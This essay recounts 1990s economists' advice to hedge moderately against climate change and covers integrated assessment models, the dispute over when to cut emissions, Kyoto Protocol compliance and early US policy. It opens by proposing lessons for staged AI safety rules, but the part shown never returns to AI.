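# What became of the 1990s advice to hedge moderately against climate change, and what it suggests for AI

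## What climate economists advised in the 1990s

In the first half of the 1990s, a small group of economists, most of them American, advised governments to hedge moderately against climate change, since nobody knew how bad it would be. They recommended that governments put a small price on carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions right away, let it rise over time, pay for research, and tighten policy sharply if climate change turned out to be severe. Since 2023, some governments and AI companies have adopted safety rules on a similar plan, with light duties first and heavier ones later, so what became of the climate advice is of some interest for AI policy too.

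### Why the advice came in steps

Burning coal, oil and gas releases CO2, and about half of each year's emissions stay in the air, so the total builds up. Before industrialisation the atmosphere held roughly 275 parts of CO2 per million; by 1990 it held 353. Warming depends on this accumulated stock and hardly at all on what any single year adds, so cuts in emissions take effect slowly. *Sequential climate change policy* (Parson and Karwat, 2011), a survey of this literature, lists several delays. New investments and habits take years to spread through an economy, lower emissions change the stock only gradually, and the oceans absorb heat, which slows the rise in temperature. Even extreme cuts might take decades to make a visible difference to the climate.

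Uncertainty makes this worse. The United Nations' scientific panel put climate sensitivity, the eventual warming caused by doubling the CO2 in the air, between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, with a best guess of 2.5°C. Estimates of the damage from that warming were even vaguer. Parson and Karwat point out that a government facing delays but no uncertainty could write its whole schedule of cuts on the first day, while one facing uncertainty but no delays could wait and respond to whatever happened. A government facing both has to start early, using estimates it knows are poor, and then revise.

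### The models and the carbon price

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, complained in 1992 that the treaty talks and calls for severe curbs had gone ahead with little regard to what economists knew about costs and benefits. *Rolling the 'Dice'* (Nordhaus, 1992) offered a remedy, the Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy model, or DICE. It was one of the first integrated assessment models, computer models that combine the economy, emissions and climate to compare the costs and benefits of policies. In DICE, output produces emissions, emissions add to the stock of CO2, the stock raises the temperature, and warming destroys a share of output. The computer then searches for the path of saving and emission cuts that gives the highest total welfare over 400 years. Each year's welfare is the population multiplied by the logarithm of consumption per person, discounted by 3% for each year into the future.

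Much of the result follows from the cost curve. In DICE, cutting emissions by a fraction *z* below their expected path costs a share of world output equal to 0.0686 × *z* to the power 2.887. A 10% cut therefore costs about 0.01% of output, and a 50% cut about 0.9%, a hundred times as much. Small cuts are so cheap that almost any estimate of climate damage justifies them, but deep cuts cost enough that the optimal policy in a model that heavily discounts the future is to delay them.

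Nordhaus (1992), in *An Optimal Transition Path for Controlling Greenhouse Gases*, compared five policies. He found that a modest carbon tax was efficient, while rigid targets for stabilising emissions or the climate had significant net costs. His best path cut emissions to about 10% below the level they would otherwise reach, and to 15% below it in the following century, although that level itself more than tripled by 2100. Freezing emissions would have caused a net loss worth 0.7% of discounted future consumption.

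A carbon price is a charge on emissions, imposed through a tax or tradable permits. Nordhaus later gave an example in *The Climate Casino* of a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year and pays $1,000 for it. If half the power comes from coal and half from gas, generating it emits 8 tons of CO2, so a price of $25 per ton adds $200 to the bill. The household then has a reason to use less electricity, and the power company has a reason to burn less coal.

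Not all climate scientists disliked the exercise. One at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, whose simplified climate model Nordhaus had built into DICE, called it "a giant methodological step forward" in *Pondering greenhouse policy*. Nordhaus won the 2018 Nobel Prize in economics for this line of work. In *Rolling the DICE in the Corridors of Power*, Aldy and Stavins credit him with significant influence on American policy.

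### Insurance against bad news

The first version of DICE did not model learning. Nordhaus entered central estimates, and the model returned one path. Alan Manne of Stanford University and Richard Richels of the Electric Power Research Institute, the American utilities' research body, made uncertainty central to their analysis. *Buying Greenhouse Insurance* (Manne and Richels 1992) treated early action as a premium that a society pays against a loss it may never suffer. Manne and Richels stressed that cutting emissions was only one possible response. They also expected unlimited carbon-free energy to become available by about 2030, at some $200 per ton of carbon above the cost of fossil alternatives, which is a reason to expect later cuts to be cheaper than early ones. Their hedge was to cut emissions to about 12% below the expected path by 2000. *The Greenhouse Debate* (Manne and Richels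 1995) described the policymaker's task as balancing the risks of waiting against those of premature action.

Insurance makes sense only when a decision must be made before the facts are known. Economists distinguished two cases. In "learn then act", the government learns which outcome it faces and then picks the best policy for it. In "act then learn", it chooses a near-term policy, learns the outcome at a set date, and then revises the policy. The expected result of learning first is never worse, and the difference between the two results is the value of early information. Acting first leads to a hedge, which Parson and Karwat report fell, in model after model, between the policies that would suit the good and the bad outcome.

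In *A sequential-decision strategy for abating climate change* (1992), James Hammitt and Robert Lempert of the RAND Corporation and the climate scientist Michael Schlesinger approached the same question without putting a money value on climate damage. They assumed that governments would eventually set a ceiling for warming and meet it as cheaply as possible, and they compared two policies for the decade from 1992 to 2002. The moderate policy was energy conservation alone, and the aggressive one added a switch to other fuels. Which was cheaper over the long run depended on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases and on how tight the ceiling turned out to be.

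| Warming from doubled CO2 | The moderate start is cheaper if the ceiling is above |
|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 2.9°C |
| 2.5°C | 2.1°C |
| 1.5°C | 1.5°C |
| 0.5°C | 0.9°C |

At the best-guess climate sensitivity of 2.5°C, the 2°C ceiling that governments later adopted is almost exactly on the line between limits that favour a gentle start and limits that don't, so by this reckoning the case for a gentle start was never overwhelming.

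The choice between a moderate and an aggressive start also didn't seem to have enormous stakes. Lempert, Schlesinger and Hammitt (1994), in *The impact of potential abrupt climate changes on near-term policy choices*, added sudden changes in the ocean and the carbon cycle and still found the two starts close in cost. With a climate sensitivity of 2.5°C and a warming ceiling of 3°C, the moderate start cost $13 billion a year and the aggressive start $22 billion. With a ceiling of 1.5°C, they cost $249 billion and $227 billion. What governments learned about the climate therefore affected costs far more than how they had begun. Still, wrongly choosing the moderate start added $22 billion a year under the tighter ceiling, while wrongly choosing the aggressive one added $9 billion under the looser ceiling, so the moderate start is better only if the tighter ceiling is thought fairly unlikely.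 The calculation also assumes that a decade of research settles the science, which the three researchers conceded was almost certainly too optimistic.

Cheaper clean technology helped under every ceiling. Lempert and Hammitt (1993), in *Global warming, let's take this decade to prepare*, therefore concluded that rich countries should spend the 1990s preparing rather than arguing over targets and timetables. They recommended research into emission-reducing technologies, institutional reform and technical aid to developing countries, so that the world could make very large cuts later if it had to.

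### Seven models and one bad case

The fullest statement of the moderate hedge came from the Energy Modeling Forum, a Stanford programme in which separate teams run the same cases through their own models. Seven teams examined hedging for its fourteenth study, and Manne reported the results in *Climate Change*, the workshop proceedings edited by Nakićenović, Nordhaus and colleagues (1996). He compared the policymaker to a driver on a foggy road. The driver wants to get there quickly, but the right speed depends on how far he can see and how fast he can brake or turn, not on the assumption that his brakes will fail.

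The teams agreed on two possible worlds, a base case that used each model's ordinary assumptions and a bad case in which climate sensitivity was 2.3°C higher and a given amount of warming did 7.8 times as much damage. They took the bad-case numbers from surveys of experts' own probabilities, averaging the worst 5% of each distribution. *Exercises in hedging against extreme consequences of global change* (Yohe 1996) describes one of the seven models in full. There, 3°C of warming would cost about 12.5% of world output in the bad case, compared with 1.6% in the base case. Each of the two changes had a probability of 5%, and the teams treated them as independent, so the bad case had a probability of 0.25%. The teams assumed that everyone would find out just after 2020 which world they were in, but no such clear answer came then.

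For the year 2000, most of the models gave a carbon tax of $5 to $10 per ton, rising over time. It was not efficient in any of the models to stabilise world emissions before 2020, and Manne remarked with some surprise that the average hedged path was quite close to the base case. After 2020 the paths split. The tax fell back if the news was good, but if it was bad the tax jumped above $100 per ton, and above $1,000 in some models. In four of the seven models, emissions then fell to almost nothing by the end of the century.

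These prices are per ton of carbon. Manne leaves the unit implicit, but Yohe gives his prices in 1990 dollars per tonne of carbon. A ton of carbon makes about 3.7 tons of CO2, so one dollar per ton of carbon equals about 27 cents per ton of CO2. The advised opening tax was therefore about $1.40 to $2.70 per ton of CO2, which would have added between one and three cents to the price of a gallon of gasoline and at most about $22 a year to the bill of Nordhaus's household. The jump to $100 per ton of carbon is equivalent to $27 per ton of CO2.

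Yohe's results for his middle projection of emissions show how the hedge worked over time.

| Carbon tax, 1990 dollars per ton of carbon | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case, known from the start | 1.74 | 4.18 | 8.07 | 11.46 |
| Hedge, then good news | 2.86 | 6.92 | 13.71 | 11.08 |
| Hedge, then bad news | 2.86 | 6.92 | 13.71 | 210.49 |
| Bad case, known from the start | 24.50 | 58.96 | 120.73 | 163.20 |

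The hedge raises the early tax by about two thirds, which is very little money because the tax starts so small. If the news is bad, the tax then has to rise fifteenfold in ten years, to a higher level than a government that had known from the start would have reached by then. World emissions fall by a third over the same decade. Making the bad case twenty times as likely, at 5%, raises the hedging tax for 2020 from about $14 to $25. The early tax can stay this low because the model assumes that governments will tighten policy sharply when the bad news arrives. That later tightening provides most of the protection, and none of the seven teams modelled a government that learns the bad news and fails to act on it.

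The teams disagreed about how fast an economy could change course. In the bad case, emissions only levelled off from the middle of the century in three of the models but headed toward zero in the other four. Manne acknowledged that opinions would differ on whether such rates of change were reasonable, since that depends on the inertia of the energy system and the cost of an abrupt change. The size of the hedge also depended on the type of risk. A 5% chance of high climate sensitivity alone hardly changed Yohe's early tax, whereas a 5% chance of high damage more than doubled it, so the hedge depended mainly on damage, the quantity economists knew least about.

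Economists advised governments to adopt a small tax, raise it steadily, keep up intensive research to narrow the uncertainties and lower the cost of conservation and low-carbon energy, and be ready to change course sharply after bad news. Manne wrote that "delay should not be confused with inaction" and that it was misleading to read a hedging strategy as a case for doing nothing.

### The case for doing more

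Some of the disagreement came from inside the same school. A year after his first hedging study, Yohe (1997), in *Uncertainty, short-term hedging and the tolerable window approach*, stopped trying to price climate damage and started from limits that a German government advisory board had proposed, which were no more than 1.5°C of further warming and no more than 0.2°C in any decade. He compared these with a looser version that allowed 2.5°C in total, and assumed that the world would not know until 2020 which of the two it needed. Preparing for the loose limits and then needing the strict ones led to an expected cost of $101.7 trillion, against $83.8 trillion with the right preparation. Preparing for the strict limits when the loose ones were enough cost about $15.0 trillion, against $14.8 trillion with the right preparation.

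Strict early cuts, holding emissions near their 1990 level until at least 2020, therefore had the lower expected cost as long as the strict limits had more than about an 11% chance of proving right. (The costs just given would put the threshold even lower.) Yohe called the hypothesis startling. It follows from the limit on warming per decade, which restricts emissions almost at once and, if breached, cannot be made up for by later cuts. A cap on total warming, by contrast, lets a government emit now and make up for it later, as Richels also argued in 1996 with Tom Wigley and Jae Edmonds in a paper on the timing of cuts.

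Yohe wanted more detailed models to test the result before anyone gave it much credence. The expected cost at the break-even point was about $21 trillion, close to the world's entire output in 1990, and he asked whether there were better uses for that much money. The strict limits rested partly on treating a sea-level rise of more than 30 centimetres as intolerable, which he thought was a poor definition for rich countries, though perhaps a fair one for poor countries.

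The recommended emissions cuts also depended on how the models were built. Fiddaman (1995), in *Formulation Experiments with a Simple Climate/Economy Model*, rebuilt parts of Nordhaus's DICE model. One change made the energy sector path dependent, so that early choices make some later choices harder or easier, and another let technology improve in response to what happens in the model. His changes generally led to substantially deeper recommended cuts than Nordhaus had found.

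The best-known advocate of strong action among the economists was William Cline. Cline, in *Modelling economically efficient abatement of greenhouse gases*, summarises the case from his 1992 book. He proposed cutting world emissions by a third, to 4 billion tons of carbon a year, and holding them there. He looked three centuries ahead, far past the usual doubling of CO2, and found about 10°C of warming by 2300 if nobody intervened, with damage of 6 to 12% of output. Over that horizon almost everything depends on the discount rate, which economists build up as

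*discount rate = ρ + θ × g*

where *g* is the growth of income per person, *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its worth as people get richer, and *ρ* is the markdown applied to later people's welfare simply because they live later. Cline set *ρ* at zero, *θ* at 1.5 and growth at 1%, which gives 1.5%, or about 2% after an allowance for displaced investment. Nordhaus used 3% for *ρ*, and his total came to 6% at the growth rates of the time.

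Cline objected that a *ρ* of 3% justifies taking $370 from equally rich descendants 200 years from now to give people today one extra dollar. Nordhaus replied that a rate of zero did not fit observed interest rates. Cline answered that the real return on US Treasury bills had averaged only 0.3% over 60 years, and that market rates should not decide the matter anyway. He then ran DICE himself and, with *ρ* at 3%, reproduced Nordhaus's emissions cuts of 10 to 15%. At 0.5%, the optimal cut reached about 50% by 2100, with a tax that started at $45 per ton of carbon. At zero, the optimal policy came close to Cline's own programme. Climate research before a decision date would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what people today owe future generations.

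The benefits of his own programme were 1.3 times its costs, but only because he gave the high-damage outcome three times the weight of the low-damage one. Without that weighting, the ratio fell to 0.7. But neither he nor Nordhaus had put a figure on a catastrophe such as a shutdown of the ocean circulation that warms northern Europe, and leaving it out biases both calculations towards doing less.

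For the first decade, though, Cline recommended much the same thing as the others. His plan had two phases, the first milder "pending further scientific confirmation", with emissions 10 to 15% below their expected path and a tax of perhaps $20 to $25 per ton of carbon. The tax was several times the $5 to $10 in the seven-model comparison, but the emissions cut was close to Nordhaus's 9% by 1995 and Manne and Richels's 12% by 2000. He expected the recommendations to differ only after that, if science confirmed the danger. Politicians had already promised as much as the economists asked. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, the industrial countries had essentially agreed to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, which Cline estimated to be the same 10 to 15% cut.

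## The Kyoto Protocol and the dispute over when to cut emissions

The Rio promise was a non-binding aim for the year 2000, with no target for later years. It was part of the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, the treaty that governments signed at the 1992 summit. The treaty's long-term objective was to stabilise greenhouse gases in the air at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but governments did not specify that level.

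In Berlin in 1995, the parties to the UN climate convention gave their diplomats two years to agree on national emission ceilings for the early twenty-first century. Jacoby, Prinn and Schmalensee (1997) describe these instructions, which became known as the Berlin Mandate, in *Needed: A Realistic Strategy for Global Warming*. To make agreement more likely, the diplomats were not to ask developing countries for any cuts, although those countries already produced about half of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The talks soon narrowed to how much each rich country would promise to cut by about 2010. The European Union proposed 15% below 1990 levels by 2010, and the Alliance of Small Island States proposed 20% by 2005.

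This was very different from a small carbon price that rises over time. In the seven-model comparison, even stabilising world emissions before 2020 had not been efficient. Several of the same economists therefore objected to the Berlin approach, and from 1996 to 1998 they and their critics argued in print about when to make the cuts.

### A later path to the same concentration

A 1996 paper in *Nature* by Wigley, Richels and Edmonds, *Economic and environmental choices in the stabilization of atmospheric CO2 concentrations*, set off the dispute. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific panel, had drawn illustrative paths that stabilised CO2 at levels from 350 to 750 parts per million. Some readers concluded that emissions had to drop below their expected course at once, whatever the final level. Wigley, Richels and Edmonds drew new paths to the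 same concentrations that allowed for the world's heavy dependence on fossil fuels. On these paths, emissions follow their expected course at first and then drop below it more sharply than on the IPCC's paths. For a ceiling of 550 parts per million, about twice the pre-industrial level, emissions rise for some 40 years, from just under 7 billion tons of carbon a year to about 11 billion, before they fall.

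They gave four reasons why the later path might cost less, which Tol (1998) lists in *The Optimal Timing of Greenhouse Gas Emission Abatement*. Power stations last for decades, so a slow start lets owners replace them when they wear out instead of scrapping them early. Alternatives to fossil fuels will probably get cheaper. Money not spent on cuts today can earn a return. At 5% a year, $31 invested in 1996 would pay for a $100 cut in 2020. Lastly, the oceans and plants have more time to absorb CO2 emitted early, so a path with high early emissions allows larger total emissions.

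The IPCC's *Stabilization of Atmospheric Greenhouse Gases* (1997) quantified this last effect. On the panel's own path to 550 parts per million, the world could emit 870 billion tons of carbon between 1991 and 2100. On the later path it could emit 990 billion, about a seventh more. For a ceiling of 450, the two totals were almost the same, at 630 and 650 billion. Under a low ceiling, the budget runs out so quickly that there is little room to change when emissions occur, and much of the later argument depended on this point.

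The later path also means somewhat more warming along the way. The section *Critical Factors Affecting the Timing of Emissions Reductions* in the IPCC's 2001 assessment cites differences between the two paths to 550 of up to 0.2°C in temperature and 4 centimetres in sea level by 2100.

Two of the four reasons for waiting only work if somebody prepares. Tol remarks that "no abatement now" therefore does not mean "no action now". The IPCC made the same point about the studies that had found modest early cuts to be cheapest, stating explicitly that a path to stabilisation is not a "wait and see" strategy. Equipment that people buy today will still be running when the limits take effect, so it already has to emit less than it otherwise would. New energy sources take many years to reach the market, so research has to be funded now. The studies also assumed that governments and firms would immediately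 take every measure that pays for itself, and some of those measures need government action.

### Pricing the Berlin Mandate

Richels, Edmonds and Wigley, joined by Howard Gruenspecht, then applied the argument to the Berlin talks in a study in the proceedings edited by Nakićenović and colleagues. They examined a proposal close to that of the island states. The mostly rich countries of the OECD would return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, cut them a further 20% by 2010 and hold them there, while other countries faced no limit. The researchers used four models of the energy system and the economy to estimate the costs up to 2050, discounted at 5% a year.

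In the strictest case, each OECD region had to meet its limit every year by itself. Averaged over the four models, the losses grew to 2.4% of the OECD's output by 2020, or roughly $400 billion a year in the economy of the time. When OECD countries could pay for cuts elsewhere in the world, where many are cheaper, the global cost fell by well over half. Another case fixed only each region's total emissions for the half-century, so the region could choose when to cut. When countries could choose both where and when to cut, the cost fell by more than 80% for the same total emissions.

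The team also tested weaker targets. Holding OECD emissions at 1990 levels cost 40% to 70% as much as the full 20% cut, because emissions would otherwise have kept growing. None of the cases stabilised world emissions, since countries outside the OECD already produced more than half of them and were growing faster.

The study has several limits, most of which its authors state. It covers the costs of cutting emissions but not the damage that cuts prevent, so it can't show how much to cut. The models assume full employment and immediate adjustment to new policies, so they probably underestimate the cost of sudden changes. They also assume that technology improves at the same rate with or without climate policy, which may overstate the cost of early cuts.

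Even with full freedom over timing, the cheapest path in this study included some early cuts. Richels and the others wrote that their reasons for delaying cuts did not justify deferring them indefinitely, because total emissions were limited and continued delay would soon exceed the limit. They also asked how countries could be held to "a credible path toward fulfilling commitments", and suggested a cap on each country's cumulative emissions, with a formal plan and periodic reviews. They did not work out what would happen if a country used up its allowance early and then declined to make up for it with later cuts, though the 80% saving depends on that not happening.

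### The replies

Michael Grubb, of the Royal Institute of International Affairs in London, replied in the same proceedings. He thought that for every economic argument for delay there was another for starting soon, and that the models mainly included the arguments for delay.

Some of Grubb's objections concerned technology. He argued that firms develop most of it, and that they do so for markets they can already see. The cost of wind power had fallen threefold in the 1980s after California created an artificial market for it. If costs usually fall this way, delaying emissions cuts also delays the cheap technology that was supposed to justify the delay. Grubb called the deferral plan "do R&D, then sprint" and preferred to cut emissions steadily, using the cheap options as they came up. He also pointed out that old industries defend themselves. Central European firms had developed refrigerators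 that ran on hydrocarbons in the 1930s, but the technology declined once chlorofluorocarbons took over the market, and engineers revived it only when governments banned those chemicals for damaging the ozone layer.

Grubb also estimated that the later path to 550 meant investing over the next few decades in at least as much new fossil-fuel equipment as the world's energy systems then contained, and replacing it with something else in the decades after that. Cities, roads and mines change more slowly still. This would be difficult even if everyone knew that 550 was the right ceiling. If the world followed the path until 2020 and then learned that it must stay below 450, he estimated, it would have about 30 years to dismantle or convert more than two thirds of its carbon-based infrastructure. The warming effect of CO2 would also rise about 30% faster over the first half of the century on the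 550 path, which matters if people and ecosystems suffer more from fast change than from slow change.

He also doubted that the late path was politically feasible. Governments that had put off action for another couple of decades probably could not, or would not, impose such an abrupt change, he argued, so starting on that path "would probably not deliver the objective claimed". None of the models in this dispute represented the possibility that governments would fail to follow through.

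Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, put the point about slow-changing systems into a model. They made the cost of cutting emissions in any year proportional to

*x² + D² × A²*

where *x* is the share of emissions cut, *A* is how much that share has risen since the year before, and *D* is the time in years that the energy system needs to change. The first term is the standing cost of a cut and the second is the cost of getting there quickly. Suppose a country deepens its cut by one percentage point a year. With *D* at 20 years, the speed alone costs as much as maintaining a 20% cut. With *D* at 50, it costs as much as maintaining a 50% cut.

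According to the three researchers, existing models implied a *D* of about 20, which suits cars, appliances and power stations. They thought 40 to 60 was more realistic, since new energy sources had historically taken about 50 years to grow from 1% to half of their potential. They ran both 20 and 50, with discount rates of 3% and 5%, and looked for the cheapest way to stay below a ceiling. Some runs assumed that the ceiling was known from the start. Others assumed that it was equally likely to be 450, 550 or 650 parts per million, and that the answer would become known in 2020 or 2035.

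| Ceiling (parts per million of CO2) | Cheapest cut in world emissions by 2020 | Added cost of starting in 2020 instead of 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 450, known from the start | 19–24% | 25–72% |
| 550, known from the start | 3–7% | 2–10% |
| 650, known from the start | 3% | 4% |
| 450, 550 or 650, known in 2020 | 9–14% | not given |
| 450, 550 or 650, known in 2035 | 21% | not given |

The 650 and 2035 rows each come from a single run, with *D* at 50.

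When the ceiling is uncertain, the cheapest early cut is two to three times the cut for a known ceiling of 550, even though 550 is the average of the three possible ceilings. This is because cutting too little early is a more expensive mistake than cutting too much. If the ceiling turns out to be 650, the world will have spent a little too much, but if it turns out to be 450, the world will have to overhaul its energy system quickly. If the ceiling becomes known in 2035 instead of 2020, the cheapest early cut is nearly as large as it would be for a known ceiling of 450.

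This argument for a larger hedge came from people who accepted the logic of hedging. The world cut of 9 to 14% by 2020 was close to the cut of about 10% that Nordhaus had recommended in 1992, although the newer figure came on top of measures that pay for themselves and would be about twice as large for the rich countries if they made the whole cut. In the seven-model comparison, by contrast, the average hedged path had stayed close to doing nothing. The camps disagreed mostly about how fast an energy system could change and how likely a low ceiling was.

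Azar (1998), in *The timing of CO2 emissions reductions*, reached much the same view. He wrote that the arguments about timing could not be assessed without first discussing the ceiling on CO2 concentrations. A low ceiling would make early efforts necessary, whereas a high one, say 650 parts per million, would require little over the following couple of decades. Economists could not choose the ceiling on their own, since the choice depends on how much climate damage people are willing to risk.

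Tol raised a problem with any plan that leaves its heaviest costs until the end. He found that the cheapest schedule of cuts started low, though never at zero, and rose over time under nearly every assumption he tried. But this schedule places a growing burden, relative to income, on each later generation. If today's government sets a ceiling by balancing costs against damage, a later government will face higher costs for about the same benefit, and so will have a reason to loosen the ceiling. An earlier government could set aside money as compensation, but a later one could accept it and loosen the ceiling anyway. Tol proposed sharing the cost equally across generations relative to income, which means larger cuts early on, though they would still rise over time.

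Later assessments did not settle the dispute in favour of either side. The IPCC's 2001 review of the timing literature noted that every model shifted some cuts into the future when costs were expected to fall, but that the size of the shift depended on how technology improves, for which no adequate theory existed. Improvement through research strengthens the case for later cuts, while improvement through use has some effects that favour earlier cuts and others that favour later ones. Ha-Duong and his colleagues had expected that adding learning through use to slow-changing systems would favour still more early action, but Schwoon and Tol (2004) found the combined result ambiguous. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) criticised the original question as misleading because it treated the problem as a fixed carbon budget to spread over a century, when governments do not have to bind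 their successors and can correct course as they learn.

### What governments chose in Kyoto

In December 1997, in Kyoto, 38 industrial and formerly communist countries accepted limits on their average greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. Together, the limits came to about 5% below 1990 levels. The European Union promised a cut of 8%, the United States 7%, and Canada and Japan 6%, while Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 levels.

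The economists got part of what they wanted. Countries could trade emission allowances and earn credits for cuts in developing countries through the Clean Development Mechanism, which gave the treaty some of the flexibility over place that had greatly reduced costs in the four-model study. The treaty allowed very little flexibility over time beyond averaging over five years, and it set no carbon price and no path for the decades after 2012. Azar observed that policymakers had adopted near-term targets despite the well-known claim that later cuts would be cheaper.

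Nordhaus and Boyer (1999) sharply criticized the treaty in *Requiem for Kyoto*. Using a version of Nordhaus's model with separate regions, they estimated its net cost at $716 billion in present value, with the United States bearing almost two thirds, and its benefits at one seventh of its costs. They argued that the treaty achieved its small reduction in temperature at almost eight times the cost of a plan that made the cuts where and when they were cheapest. *Benefits & Costs of Kyoto*, another economic analysis from this period, concluded that catastrophes would have to be "exceedingly likely" for the treaty to make sense. The one-seventh figure is an estimate that depends on assumptions about damage and the discount rate, the same ones on which Nordhaus and Cline had differed. The comparison with the cheaper plan is more reliable because both plans reach the same temperature, so the result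 doesn't depend on the value of the damage.

Jacoby and colleagues, writing before the conference, were fairly relaxed about national ceilings as an experiment but worried that the fight over targets for 2010 would crowd out work that would matter more if climate change proved serious. The toughest proposal they examined, the European Union's 15% cut, would lower the warming expected by 2100 by only about 20% in their middle forecast, even if rich countries and the former Soviet bloc held to it for the whole century. If those countries alone had to keep the world on course for 550 parts per million, their emissions would have to fall below zero around 2050. The EU plan would therefore do too little if the threat was real and waste a lot of money if it wasn't. They wanted governments to spend on new technology and start building institutions that could add countries and tighten limits as the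 science developed. Their model was the world trade system, which they noted had taken 50 years of hard work.

Some economists defended the Kyoto Protocol. *You're Getting Warmer* presents the treaty's flexibility mechanisms as a good foundation to build on. Whether this was right depended on later rounds adding countries and setting stricter limits.

### Who met the targets

The United States never ratified the treaty, for domestic political reasons, and it came into force without the US in February 2005. Canada had ratified in 2002, with a target of 6% below its 1990 emissions, but by 2008 its emissions were about 24% above the 1990 level. To meet the target, it would have had to cut emissions by about a quarter within a few years or buy many allowances abroad. In 2011 Stephen Harper's government announced that Canada would withdraw. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen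 days before the first commitment period ended.

The countries that stayed in the protocol did well on paper. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period*, reviewed the final accounts, which became available at the end of 2015. Of the 36 countries that took part fully, only nine emitted more than their targets allowed, and all nine made up the difference with allowances or credits from elsewhere. Together, the 36 emitted an average of 2.4 billion tons of CO2 a year less than their combined target allowed.

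Most of that surplus came from a generous starting point. Emissions in the former Soviet bloc collapsed along with its economies after 1990, so targets tied to the 1990 level left those countries with a large margin that had nothing to do with climate policy. Critics called this margin "hot air", and Shishlov and colleagues put it at 2.2 billion tons a year, over nine tenths of the total by which the group beat its target. Rules on counting forests and land use contributed another 0.4 billion, and the total would have been about 1 billion smaller with the United States and Canada in the group. The researchers stress that removing any one of these factors would not have pushed the group over its limit, but subtracting all three turns the 2.4 billion surplus into a shortfall of about 1.2 billion. This rough calculation suggests that the targets were easy to meet mainly because of the 1990 baseline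 and the absence of the United States and Canada.

Their study doesn't estimate how much domestic climate policies lowered emissions, or how much production, along with its emissions, moved to countries without targets. Full compliance is therefore weak evidence that Kyoto changed much. Some countries did adopt policies to meet their targets, and some of those policies lowered emissions. The record for 1990 to 2004 looks similar to the final accounts. Emissions in the industrial and formerly communist countries fell by 3.3% over that period, and economic restructuring in the formerly communist ones explains a good part of the fall.

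The disappointing climate policy of these years did not test the moderate hedge, because the agreement governments negotiated was built on the rival plan of strict, early, dated targets for the countries most able to meet them. The agreement was not a clean test of that plan either, since the largest rich emitter stayed out and surplus allowances from the Soviet collapse took most of the pressure off the countries that stayed in. But it does show that early targets also depend on follow-through. Several countries with limits in the first period accepted none for the second, which ran to 2020. Canada let its emissions grow for a decade, found the remaining cut too expensive, and dropped its strict early target. Tol had expected later governments to do the same under a lenient target.

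## United States policy from 1997 to 2010

Most of the economists who recommended a moderate hedge worked in the United States. The country stayed out of Kyoto and had no binding limit on its emissions, so its government was as free as any to try their advice.

### The Senate vote before Kyoto

An American president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. On 25 July 1997, more than four months before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for *Senate Resolution 98*, a non-binding statement of what it would accept. The resolution is usually called Byrd-Hagel, after the Democrat Robert Byrd and the Republican Chuck Hagel. Under its terms, a treaty had to set scheduled limits for developing countries in the same period as for rich countries, and it could not seriously harm the American economy. Diplomats had already agreed in Berlin to ask nothing of developing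 countries, so the Senate was rejecting the basis of the talks.

The senators agreed on much less than the vote count suggests. In the debate, printed in the *Congressional Record* (1997), Hagel argued that scientists had not come close to showing there was a problem. Byrd thought they had shown enough to justify acting at once. He wanted every country to make a first commitment that "could be relatively modest, pacing upwards", close to what the economists had advised. John Kerry of Massachusetts quoted the National Academy of Sciences, which had described spending on emission cuts as insurance against dramatic surprises. He also warned that some of the resolution's supporters wanted no treaty at all.

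Kerry and Hagel then disagreed about emissions trading. Kerry praised the American market in sulphur dioxide permits, which had cut that pollutant faster than expected, and wanted the same for CO2. Hagel said he opposed trading of any sort. Yet in the four-model study of the Berlin proposals, letting rich countries pay for cuts elsewhere had lowered the global cost by well over half, so a senator worried mainly about cost would have wanted trading.

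To show the economic harm, Hagel cited Charles River Associates, which he described as a leading economic modelling firm. It had estimated that holding emissions at 1990 levels would reduce growth by 1% a year at first and by 3% later. The Clinton administration had just given up on producing its own estimate, so the senators had no official figure to compare with it. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998, but President Clinton never submitted it to the Senate.

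### Slow, stop and reverse

George W. Bush ended the remaining chance that the United States would ratify the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001, two months after taking office. In *Text of a Letter from the President to Senators Hagel, Helms, Craig* (2001), he told four Republican senators that he opposed the treaty because it exempted 80% of the world and would seriously harm the economy. He cited the Senate's 95 to 0 vote. He also refused to limit CO2 from power plants, giving high energy prices and incomplete science among his reasons. This broke a campaign pledge and followed intense lobbying by the coal industry, according to ABC News's *Bush Reverses Course on Carbon Dioxide* (2001).

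Eleven months later he announced an alternative. Bush (2002), in *Remarks Announcing the Clear Skies and Global Climate Change Initiatives*, called wise action "an insurance policy against future risks", an image Manne and Richels had used ten years earlier. The country would slow the growth of its emissions and then, "as science justifies", stop and reverse it. The first step was to cut greenhouse gas intensity, the emissions per unit of economic output, by 18% in ten years. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2002), this meant a cut from 183 to 151 metric tons per million dollars of output.

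Emissions can rise even when an intensity target is met, because the economy grows. Emissions equal intensity multiplied by output, so if output grows by 3% a year, emissions stay level only if intensity falls by about 3% a year. The 18% target required a fall of about 2% a year. Government forecasters expected a fall of 14%, or about 1.5% a year, without any new policy.

The General Accounting Office (2003), the audit agency of Congress, calculated in testimony that under the plan emissions would rise by 13% between 2002 and 2012 instead of 19%, making the total for the period 2% lower. It found no stated reason for choosing the 18% target. The administration listed 30 measures that would help to meet the target but gave estimates for only 11. Only three of those estimates clearly represented new savings, and they added up to 8 million tons a year, while the plan needed about 100 million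 in 2012. The other measures may have saved more, but nobody outside the government could tell. C2ES, an American climate policy organisation, observed that emissions would keep growing at nearly the same rate as before.

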